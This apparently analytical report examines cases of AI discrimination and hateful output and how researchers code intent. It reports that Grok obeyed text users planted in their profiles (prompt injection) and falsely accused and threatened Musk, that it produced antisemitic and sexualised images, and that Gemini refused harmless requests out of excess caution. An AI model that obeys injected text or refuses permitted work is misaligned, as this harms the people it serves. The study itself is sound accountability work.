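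To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Among the patients the hospital would automatically identify, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could trace the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Outsiders studying commercial algorithms rarely have all three. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

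Nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted to disadvantage Black patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost-based measure, and that compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it. This is conjecture, because the original study analysed patient data, not the developers' deliberations. If it is right, and a careful developer would have thought to check, the fault was negligence. A hospital that read the study in 2019 and kept selecting patients by predicted cost would be more at fault, because it would at least have known about the risk.

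Obermeyer and colleagues' findings come from one algorithm at one hospital, so it is uncertain how far they extend. However, the researchers described the algorithm as typical of tools that, by industry estimates, assess about 200 million Americans a year. The number of people harmed is unknown.

The researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, used the same case to test a method for comparing possible targets before choosing one. The method needed the records of only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, so developers now have less excuse for overlooking a bad target.

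### Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk model to decide which of parents' applications for childcare allowance officials should check by hand. The office gave the model nationality itself as an input, rather than a proxy for it, though the evidence doesn't show that it did so in order to harm foreigners.

The Dutch data-protection authority described the tax office's model for scoring childcare benefit applications in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest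 scores went to officials, who could delay payment and ask for documents but could not see what had raised the scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being foreign could not produce a high score by itself, but it could help push an application into the top 100. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch.

Officials looking for organised fraud also searched the records by nationality, and these searches included dual nationals. After signs of possible fraud in 2014, they requested extra information on all Ghanaian and Bulgarian nationals who had applied for benefits in a given period. Of these, 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian nationals had applied for the childcare allowance.

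DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people were labelled fraudsters in the scandal, often over tiny mistakes on forms. Some lost their jobs, marriages and homes. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the authorities took hundreds of children from their parents, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people" & failed the public* (2024).

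The model can account for only part of this harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent fewer than 7,000 to officials between the start of 2013 and October 2018, when the office dropped the nationality indicator. Officials would have approved some of these. The office also investigated childcare agencies and their clients, and it treated small errors harshly. The Associated Press reported that a parliamentary committee found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation.

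People outside the government noticed the pattern first. A childminding agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality, according to DutchNews (2019). A nursery in Almere found that half its parents had lost the allowance, almost all of them with foreign backgrounds. The data-protection authority received its first tip in April 2017. That July, the head of the tax office told the authority that the office held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits department corrected this only in April 2019. Investigators then visited the department and obtained the scorecards listing the model's indicators.

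In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The fine comprised €750,000 for storing second nationalities that the office did not need, and €1 million each for the risk indicator and the fraud searches, both of which the authority found discriminatory. It reasoned that foreign parents could qualify for the allowance if they lived in the country lawfully, so an indicator that took account of residence status would have been a better guide to eligibility. The minister accepted the findings and said this use of nationality should never have happened.

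Even so, the tax office said it had dropped the indicator because nationality no longer improved the model's predictions. It had not acted because it recognised the discrimination, and if nationality had still been useful, the model might have gone on using it.

The level of fault varies between the practices:

- Storing second nationalities: the authority had advised against this in 2012, and the office was still doing it in 2020. This supports at least recklessness.
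- The risk indicator: the office knew that the model treated foreign applicants differently, since it had added the indicator because of patterns in its earlier checks. It is less clear whether anyone recognised this as unjustified. The 2012 advice concerned second nationalities, which the model ignored.
- The Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches: officials singled people out by nationality on purpose, although their stated aim was to find fraud.

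The authority did not have to prove hostility to find against the minister. An earlier advisory committee had concluded that the benefits department deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement. That is evidence that the department was deliberately harsh towards claimants, but not that it deliberately targeted minorities.

The Dutch parliament's inquiries examined more than the model. The government resigned in January 2021, after a committee published the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). In April 2022 the data-protection authority fined the finance ministry a further €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). A second inquiry examined 30 years of anti-fraud policy, including accusations that officials had deliberately targeted ethnic minorities (DutchNews,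 2023). It found that people who struggled with forms had less access to help, and that stricter laws led agencies to act more harshly over innocent mistakes, NL Times reported.

### Which cases come to light

Each of these cases became public because someone had unusual access or a reason to look. IPVM specialises in finding documents that surveillance companies leave online, and large newspapers have followed up its discoveries, according to The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023). Companies that keep their test reports off public websites are less likely to appear in such stories.

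Evidence can also be lost, as when a Dutch tax official deleted the results of the nationality searches, citing privacy rules. Investigators saw one monthly breakdown of applications by nationality only because an employee still had a copy. They could not establish how often the office had run that search or what it had done with the results.

An explicit rule is much easier to prove than a learned pattern. The iTutorGroup applicant exposed a rule with two applications in about a day, while Obermeyer and colleagues needed the records of almost 50,000 patients to show a learned bias. Someone who suspects a learned bias can change one detail and resubmit, but the change may shift the score without altering the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant alleges that a software vendor's screening tools discriminate. The two sides still disagree about what the tools do, according to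 Seyfarth Shaw.

The numbers of deliberate and accidental cases on record are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Crude rules are easier to catch than masking, so they are probably over-represented among proven cases of deliberate discrimination. Accidental bias can also go unrecorded, because the people it harms often have no reason to suspect it and the company may never have checked for it.

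Case reports also lag behind the technology. Almost three years passed between Huawei's test and IPVM's article, and about three between Amazon's discovery and Dastin's article. All five systems predate the widespread use of chatbots to screen applicants. If similar delays apply, the public may not learn of discrimination by systems that employers and governments adopted in 2026 until near the end of the decade.

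## Documented cases of hateful and abusive output

Hateful output is easier to recognise than a biased hiring decision, because anyone who reads it can see what is wrong. But its cause can be just as hard to establish, because users, deployers and developers can blame one another.

### Users who provoked abuse

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Some users tried to make it post abuse. Tay first repeated their messages, then began producing racially charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft deleted the worst posts but had to take Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

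Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" from Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Lee said that Microsoft had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a weakness. He called the failure to prepare for it a "critical oversight".

If this is right, the users acted on purpose and Microsoft was at most negligent, because it had considered abuse in general but missed this kind. Tay's design also contributed, since the attackers exploited an openness to strangers that Microsoft wanted. Lee said the company had expected Tay to get better by talking to more people.

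Ten years later, users did something similar to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X (formerly Twitter). In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his murder. Users had planted provocative claims in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat them, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which relayed reporting by the technology site Futurism. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which someone hides text in material that a model will read and the model treats it as an instruction.

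IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported Grok's own explanation of the cause. Such an explanation is weak evidence, because a language model produces it by predicting plausible text, without inspecting any logs. But Futurism's account of the profiles and the choice of victim both support it here, since xAI had no reason to want a bot that called for its owner's death.

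By 2026, prompt injection was a familiar problem, but no public evidence shows whether xAI's engineers knew that profile text could steer Grok's replies. If they knew and left the weakness in place without good reason, the company was reckless.

### Developers who wanted the output

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. The language model imitated users of /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. Kilcher fine-tuned an existing public model on /pol/ posts from 2016 to 2019, then used bots to post its output there without telling the users. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). The Next Web reported that they accounted for more than 10% of all posts on /pol/ on one of those days. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face,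 a site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site disabled access.

Kilcher objected when a critic described the model as "explicitly designed to produce harmful content". He called the project a "prank", said that bots and foul language were normal on /pol/, and asked critics to name one concrete harm. But he knew what the model would write. He warned that "the model is quite vile", as Fortune (2022) reported, and the documentation listed racism, sexism and antisemitism as expected output. He therefore caused the hateful text knowingly, and arguably on purpose, because no model could imitate that forum well without writing such things.

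Messages on Kilcher's public chat server give some evidence of whether he wanted to hurt or anger anyone. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, read them and found that Kilcher had first planned a research paper on whether the bots could pass as human, and had to some extent expected AI ethicists to react badly. Kurenkov found no written discussion of possible harms. He concluded that provocation was "either a desired or an expected outcome", which leaves open whether Kilcher sought it or only foresaw it. The provocation would be intentional under the MIT repository's definition in either case. Under CSET's later test, which is whether someone built or deployed the system to cause harm, the result would depend on whether Kilcher sought it.

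Kilcher's best justification was that the model could help researchers detect hate speech. Kurenkov accepted this but pointed out that Kilcher could have given the model only to researchers who asked for it, as he did with the records of the bots' conversations.

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched 91 chatbots in January 2024, including a "Talk to Adolf Hitler" bot that denies the Holocaust, according to INACH's *Antisemitism on Gab* (2025). Gab clearly labelled some of its characters as parodies, but not the Hitler ones. A year earlier, its chief executive, Andrew Torba, had urged Christians to build their own AI because mainstream tools had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Others have made similar bots on a smaller scale. The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025) describes bots with names such as "Fuhrer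 AI" that promote Hitler's genocidal ideology.

Gab also runs a general-purpose chatbot, Arya, which began answering users on X in July 2025. In *Gab AI* (2025), the advocacy group Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 56,000 replies in a few weeks. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that month, Torba told Gab's users that Arya was uncensored "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature". Blue Square asserts that Gab trained its AI on posts from its own network, but also says there is no public information about the training, so it is uncertain how Gab produced Arya's behaviour.

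Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested Arya and nine mainstream chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts started with the same prompts for every chatbot, then improvised, and collected about 180 replies from each.

| | Arya | Nine mainstream chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk replies | 162 of 180 (90%) | About 1 in 30 (3%) |
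| Replies that actively encouraged or escalated extremist views | 76% | No more than 5% for any chatbot |

Arya often added conspiracy claims that the analysts had not asked for. Every chatbot received the same opening prompts, so the users' intentions cannot explain so large a difference between them. Arya's few protective replies came in response to prompts about violence, so it could challenge users.

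The test alone does not prove that Gab intended the hateful output, since a careless developer could also release a model without safeguards. But Torba's statements make carelessness an implausible explanation for Arya. It is even less plausible for the Hitler bot, because someone had to choose that character and give it a sympathetic voice.

### Grok in 2025

Grok is harder to classify than Arya. xAI wanted Grok to be less inhibited than rival chatbots, but denied wanting the hateful output that Grok produced.

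On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white people are the victims of an extermination campaign. The Independent reported that Grok did so when a user asked whether Qatar had promised to invest in the United States, and in reply to a picture of a tiny dog. xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review early that morning and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

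The off-topic replies support this account. A model that had only learned the claim from its training data would be unlikely to mention it in a reply about a dog, whereas a standing instruction affects every conversation. The researcher Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the exact wording of the instruction, but chatbots can invent such text.

xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin (2025) noted. That omission matters for the question of fault. If a junior employee acted alone, that person acted on purpose and the company was guilty only of poor controls. If a senior executive ordered the change, the purpose was in effect xAI's own.

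Users had already found in February that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too, The Decoder (2025) reported. Even if xAI's account of the May episode is true, the company was arguably reckless, because it had known for three months that its staff could rewrite the system prompt unchecked and had not fixed this. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts, block unreviewed changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

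A more serious episode followed in July.

- For weeks, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. He wanted a less politically correct chatbot.
- On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend, xAI added an instruction to the published system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.
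- On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, and temporarily took the bot offline.
- On July 12, xAI apologised. It said that an update had been live for 16 hours, during which deprecated code made Grok echo users' posts on X, including extremist ones.

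xAI's apology showed that the "deprecated code" included written instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Someone had written these instructions deliberately, even if nobody meant to put them back into use. If Grok followed them in a thread full of Nazi jokes, it could easily produce more.

The historian Angus Johnston objected that echoing other posts could not be the whole explanation. He said that in one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok introduced antisemitism to a thread in which nobody had posted anything bigoted. The general instruction to be less politically correct might explain such a post, and so might the model's training.

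Musk also wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "MechaHitler". He said that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much bad material had entered the underlying model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes seemed to have made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic text from its training data.

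These explanations are compatible, but each supports a different finding about xAI.

| Explanation | Level of fault it would support |
|---|---|
| May: an employee made an unauthorised change | Purpose for the employee. For xAI, negligence, or recklessness because of the February episode |
| July: old instructions came back into use by mistake | Negligence, or recklessness if xAI released the update knowing that it had not tested it properly |
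| July: xAI told Grok to be less politically correct | Recklessness if xAI foresaw a substantial risk of hatred, knowledge if its tests had made hatred practically certain |
| July: the system prompt could not control what the model had learned | Recklessness if xAI knew this before the update, negligence if it should have |
| July: xAI wanted antisemitic posts | Purpose |

No public evidence supports the last explanation, and xAI's quick withdrawal of the bot counts against it, although a company might withdraw posts it had wanted once they became embarrassing. Recklessness seems more likely than negligence, because this was at least the third time in six months that a change to Grok's instructions had gone wrong, and xAI was deliberately loosening the limits on a model trained on a lot of abusive text. But Musk made his remark about the difficulty after the posts, so it does not prove what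 xAI understood beforehand.

Later evidence about Grok is mixed. France opened an investigation in November 2025 after Grok produced Holocaust denial in French, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, which covers a ranking by the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group. However, Dukić and colleagues found that Grok 4 challenged the user and offered guidance or sources of support in 136 of its 180 replies, slightly more often than any other chatbot they tested. The two groups used different tests, and neither reproduced the conditions of July 2025. Still, the result from Dukić and colleagues suggests that xAI's models do not all inherently produce the kind of hatred seen that month.

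### Sexualised images made with Grok

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The estimate for children is 0.5% of the 4.6 million, so it rests on about 100 images in the sample. The group did not look at users' prompts, so the 3 million include pictures of imaginary people as well as altered photographs of real ones.

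A user who asks for a picture of a classmate undressed is acting on purpose. This may not count as misuse in Hoffmann's sense, however, because that category covers uses that go against the developer's wishes, and xAI's wishes were unclear. X had just introduced a way to edit other people's pictures with one click. Musk joined in by asking Grok to put his own head on an image of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini. He called the result "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode, who write for the blog Techdirt. This shows that Musk knew about the trend and found at least some of it funny, but not that he approved of images of children or of people who had not consented. As more news organisations reported on the images of children, Musk warned that anyone using Grok in that way would "suffer consequences".

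xAI's level of fault therefore probably changed over a few weeks. When the feature launched, the company may have been negligent or reckless, depending on whether anyone there had considered how people would use it. "Nudify" apps already existed, so the risk was easy to foresee. Once the images were all over X and in the news, xAI knew what Grok was producing, and each further day without effective limits was a decision made with that knowledge.

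In January 2026, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. This suggests that the clean-up of old images was incomplete, but it doesn't by itself prove that the limits on making new ones failed.

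The dispute over responsibility has now reached the courts. By November 2026, xAI faced three prominent American cases, which Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, summarised from a Bloomberg investigation:

- A woman in Wisconsin alleges that someone used Grok to make sexually explicit images of her from a photograph taken when she was 14.
- A group in Tennessee is suing over naked images based on their school photographs.
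- A survivor of child sexual abuse in California alleges, in a class action, that xAI trained Grok on images of the abuse.

xAI denies responsibility and says that users generated the images. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was its first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Police have also arrested several people for using Grok in this way, in some cases after X reported them, as Masnick and Bode note.

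xAI's defence is partly right, because most of these images would not exist if users had not asked for them. But the users' purpose does not clear xAI of recklessness in offering a tool that readily made them. The defence also does not answer the California claim, because users do not choose a model's training data.

### Google's attempt to make images more diverse

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its chatbot Gemini that generated pictures of people, and paused it three weeks later. Google had deliberately tried to prevent one bias but produced another. Gizmodo Australia (2024) reported that the generator had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to draw white people.

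Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained what had happened. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Two things then went wrong:

- The tuning did not exempt requests for which a range made no sense, such as those set in a particular historical period.
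- The model became more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Raghavan wrote that "this wasn't what we intended" and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group. The historical pictures support this. Someone who wants more flattering or more frequent portrayals of Black people has no reason to ask for Black Nazis, so those images look like the result of a rule applied to cases nobody had considered. The refusals are more ambiguous, because a developer who wanted to exclude white people might have produced the same pattern. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that should work, but outsiders could not inspect the tuning to see whether Google had tried to make it work.

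Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch procedures and more testing. If the company's account is true, the fault was probably negligence, since testing a few historical prompts before launch would have revealed the problem.

In both the Gemini and July 2025 Grok episodes, companies deliberately changed how a model treated a sensitive subject and got results that they said they had not wanted. The two companies were pushing in opposite political directions. It was much easier to foresee that a chatbot with permission to offend would produce bigotry than that a request for diversity would produce images of Black Nazis.

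### What a company's own account can establish

Companies' admissions are usually more reliable than their denials. Microsoft had little to gain by admitting a critical oversight, and Google had little to gain by saying that its tuning had caused the false pictures. Torba's boast about Arya is also good evidence of what Gab wanted, although he had customers to impress. A company's statement that it did not intend a harm is weaker evidence, because the company would say so whether or not it was true.

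Outsiders can check a company's account of harmful output more easily when it publishes its system prompts, but those prompts may omit important instructions. xAI published Grok's system prompts after May 2025, so in July anyone could see the new instruction about politically incorrect claims. But the old code that xAI blamed for the July posts was not in the published prompt, and the public learned about it only because xAI described it.

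Even an honest technical explanation usually leaves out what particular people knew. xAI said what changed in May but not who changed it or why. Kilcher's chat messages are better evidence of intent than his public defence because they predate the controversy. For xAI and Google, the equivalent evidence would be internal messages, test results and records of who approved each change, but neither company published any of these with its explanations.

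A company's account can still show that it knew of a problem by a certain date. In February 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, so it could not credibly claim in May that it was unaware such changes were possible.

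## How coders and the public judge intent

Investigators can take years to establish fault in a single case. Several research teams have instead coded intent for hundreds of risks or incidents by applying short definitions to published descriptions. In the literature on AI risk, they found that unfair discrimination is nearly always presented as unintentional and that toxic content usually has no stated intent. Among reported incidents of all kinds, they coded about half as deliberate. These results depend heavily on what the coders read and how they sorted it.

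### Intent in the risk literature

The newest account of the MIT repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in March 2026, covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The documents gave enough detail to code 1,480 of these risks by cause. They presented 35% of the 1,480 as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and left the intent of the rest open. The April 2025 version, with 1,612 risks from 65 documents, had almost the same overall split and also broke the risks down by type of harm.

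| Type of harm | Share of all risks | Intentional | Unintentional | Other | AI named as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 3% | 80% | 18% | 70% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 11% | 26% | 64% | 82% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 6% | 88% | 6% | 56% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
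| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 6% |

The top three rows make up the discrimination and toxicity domain. Weighted by size, they average about 7% intentional, 52% unintentional and 42% other. The percentages in the row for unequal performance fit a total of only 16 risks, so the 6% counted as intentional is a single entry.

These are shares of risk descriptions, not of actual events. If biased hiring tools are described as a risk in 40 documents, the repository gains at least 40 entries, however often such tools cause harm. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

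Coders put so many toxicity entries under "other" because documents on toxicity often just list kinds of content that a model should not produce, such as hate speech, violence and pornography. Such a list doesn't show whether a user asked for the content, a developer wanted it or the model produced it unprompted. The coders recorded 55% of toxic-content risks as caused by AI with intent unspecified. Documents on discrimination, by contrast, usually give a cause, such as unrepresentative training data, which implies that nobody wanted the result.

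A few long lists may account for much of this. Toxic content has more entries than unfair discrimination, even though only 33% of the documents mention it, compared with 63% for discrimination. A document that mentions toxicity therefore contributes about two and a half times as many entries on average as one that mentions discrimination. The 64% reflects how these documents are written and doesn't mean that the cause is unknown in 64% of real cases.

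Wording also affects who gets the blame. If a writer said that "the model generates" stereotypes, the coder would name AI as the cause, even if the writer thought the developers were ultimately responsible. Another coder might have decided differently. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding every risk twice would have reduced errors, and that they have not tested whether independent users would apply the categories consistently.

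### Intent in reported incidents

Incident counts better reflect what has happened. The AI Incident Database has published two sets of intent codes, one assigned by a language model using MIT's definitions and one by people using CSET's original definitions.

| | MIT definitions, coded by a language model | CSET definitions, coded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 988 | 100 |
| Intentional, or "deliberate or expected" | 416 (42%) | 4 (4%) |
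| Unintentional, or accident | 560 (57%) | 72 (72%) |
| Other, or unclear | 12 (1%) | 24 (24%) |

The two sets contain different incidents, and CSET counted only the intentions of people responsible for the system, while MIT's definition can also cover an outsider who attacks it. The difference between 4% and 42% therefore doesn't show that deliberate harm has become ten times as common.

The difference in the last row of the table is more worrying. The CSET annotators found the evidence too thin or contradictory in about a quarter of cases, while the language model labelled only about one case in a hundred "other". According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classified each incident independently, and other people then reviewed their work. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, and newer incidents may be easier to judge, since a deepfake scam is plainly deliberate.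 But the model has probably also given firm labels to some incidents that a careful person would have left open.

CSET's annotators recorded uneven harm by race in 23 of 100 incidents. Only four of the 100 were deliberate or expected, so at least 19 of the 23 were accidental or unclear. This rough estimate is consistent with the view that most known discrimination by AI is unintended, but the sample is small.

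The AI Incident Database lists 219 of the 988 incidents under discrimination and toxicity, including 115 under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. MIT's AI Incident Tracker shows the automated labels in interactive charts that users can filter by both domain and intent, but its written summaries don't break this domain down by intent. The published totals allow a rough estimate. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse. If all of these were intentional, the other domains would contain 133 intentional incidents out of 705, or 19%. The share for discrimination and toxicity could be above or below that average, but much of the overall intentional share of 42% evidently comes from misuse.

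### How far to trust the automated labels

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described software that sends the reports on each incident to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which summarises them and labels the domain, cause and intent. Claude then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step, using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Claude does see that commentary when it labels intent, so a columnist's guess about a company's motives could influence the label.

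Mylius's spot-checks suggested that Claude's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, but Mylius gave no such figure for intent. Claude writes a short justification for each label, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

A later test is more encouraging, though it covered only 10 incidents. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled the incidents independently, then agreed on a final set of labels. Eight language models labelled the same incidents. On questions of cause, every model matched the final labels more often than the reviewers had at first matched each other.

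This result is weaker than it sounds, for several reasons.

- The score for cause combines entity, intent and timing. About 98% of the incidents in the tracker happened after deployment, so a model could get nearly a third of the labels right by always giving the same answer on timing. It could still be poor at judging intent.
- Matching an agreed label is easier than matching another person. Suppose that two reviewers give the same answer on 20 of 30 labels, and that each wins half of the 10 disagreements. They matched each other 67% of the time, but each matches the final labels 83% of the time. A model that scored 75% would beat the reviewers' agreement with each other and still be worse than either of them.
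- The reviewers could use only the reports. If a newspaper repeats a company's false claim that a bias was accidental, people and models may all agree on the wrong label.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative treats the study as a pilot and plans a larger one. It also intends to relabel the whole database with a better model, so the counts may change.

### Deliberate abuse filed under misuse

The main flaw in these counts is that the MIT scheme puts deliberate abuse, such as humiliating or sexual images, under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and malicious surveillance under disinformation and influence. The sexualised images that people made with Grok would fit the fraud category, and software that alerts the police to Uyghur faces could fit the disinformation category as surveillance.

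Discrimination and toxicity look accidental partly because of how the domain is defined. In the risk literature, 81% to 90% of risks in the three misuse categories are intentional, compared with 3% to 11% in the three discrimination and toxicity categories. Some of this contrast is real, since fraud is always deliberate. But if coders move deliberate abuse into a domain named after malicious actors, the risks that remain under discrimination and toxicity will look less deliberate.

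Slattery and colleagues say that a risk can belong to more than one domain, but in the tracker the model must choose one for each incident. The choice can be arbitrary. For example, the scheme lists child sexual abuse material under toxic content and humiliating or sexual images under fraud, so a fake nude of a schoolgirl fits both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested that future versions could score how relevant each domain is to an incident, which would largely solve this problem.

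The definition of toxic content is also a problem because it concerns material to which an AI system exposes its users, and many victims of generated content never use the system. One example is a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most arose from the way people used a system but harmed someone other than the user. Harm that arises from use is not always deliberate, however, since people also misuse systems through ignorance.

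Moving incidents between categories could change the counts substantially. Suppose that 40 of the 219 incidents under discrimination and toxicity are intentional (18%), and that 50 of the 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation are sexual or humiliating images that someone made on purpose. Moving those 50 to discrimination and toxicity would raise the intentional share there to 90 out of 269, or 33%. The 40 and the 50 are invented, but they show that reclassification alone could nearly double the share.

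To fix this, researchers would have to reread the misuse incidents and pick out those that demean people or target a group. Merging the two domains would not work, because the misuse incidents include ordinary scams, which have nothing to do with hatred or discrimination.

### Press reports and the changing mix

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans instead of AI. In its *AI Incident Tracker*, misuse made up 35% of all incidents at one point but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 misuse incidents in that count, 329 were in the category that includes humiliating and sexual images. Ignoring this category could cause larger errors as it grows.

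Booth (2026) wrote in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of discrimination fell in 2025. Reports of malicious use, by contrast, had risen eightfold since 2022, partly because convincing fake videos became much easier to make. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation combined.

But the database consists largely of news coverage, so it also reflects what journalists choose to report. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise in incidents is partly due to greater media scrutiny. He said that reporters cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of the resulting articles. The fall in reports of discrimination could therefore mean that journalists have turned to deepfakes, even if hiring and lending tools are as biased as before. A lending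 model that slightly disadvantages one group may never become an obvious news story the way a fake video of a politician immediately does.

New legal duties to report incidents will not fill this gap soon. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law on advanced AI require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

News stories also tend to include more information about the user than about the developer. In more than a third of incidents since 2023, the developer is unknown. When a scam spreads on Facebook, reporters can see the scam and the platform but often not the tool that produced it. A coder can then label the incident intentional because of what the scammer did, without evidence about whether the developer foresaw such use or tried to prevent it. With only one label for the whole incident, readers can't tell that the evidence of intent concerns only the scammer.

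Collecting more news would help with some of these problems. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws on sources including 674 million articles in a web archive and 8.8 million Chinese-language articles, which should reduce the dominance of English-language reports. Software first searches for terms related to AI, and a language model then classifies whether the article describes a real incident. To qualify, an article must identify the main actor, the type of incident, the AI system, and a time or place.

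This requirement makes it easier to match several articles about the same event, but it probably favours cases of deliberate harm. An article about an arrest for making deepfakes can easily include all the required details, whereas one about a general pattern of bias in hiring software may not. RiskNet also codes intent only as intentional or unintentional, so even cases that CSET's annotators would have called unclear get one of those two labels.

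### How the public judges discrimination by machines

Coders work from written definitions, but most people who react to a news story or sit on a jury do not. Experiments suggest that they judge discrimination more leniently when an algorithm carries it out.

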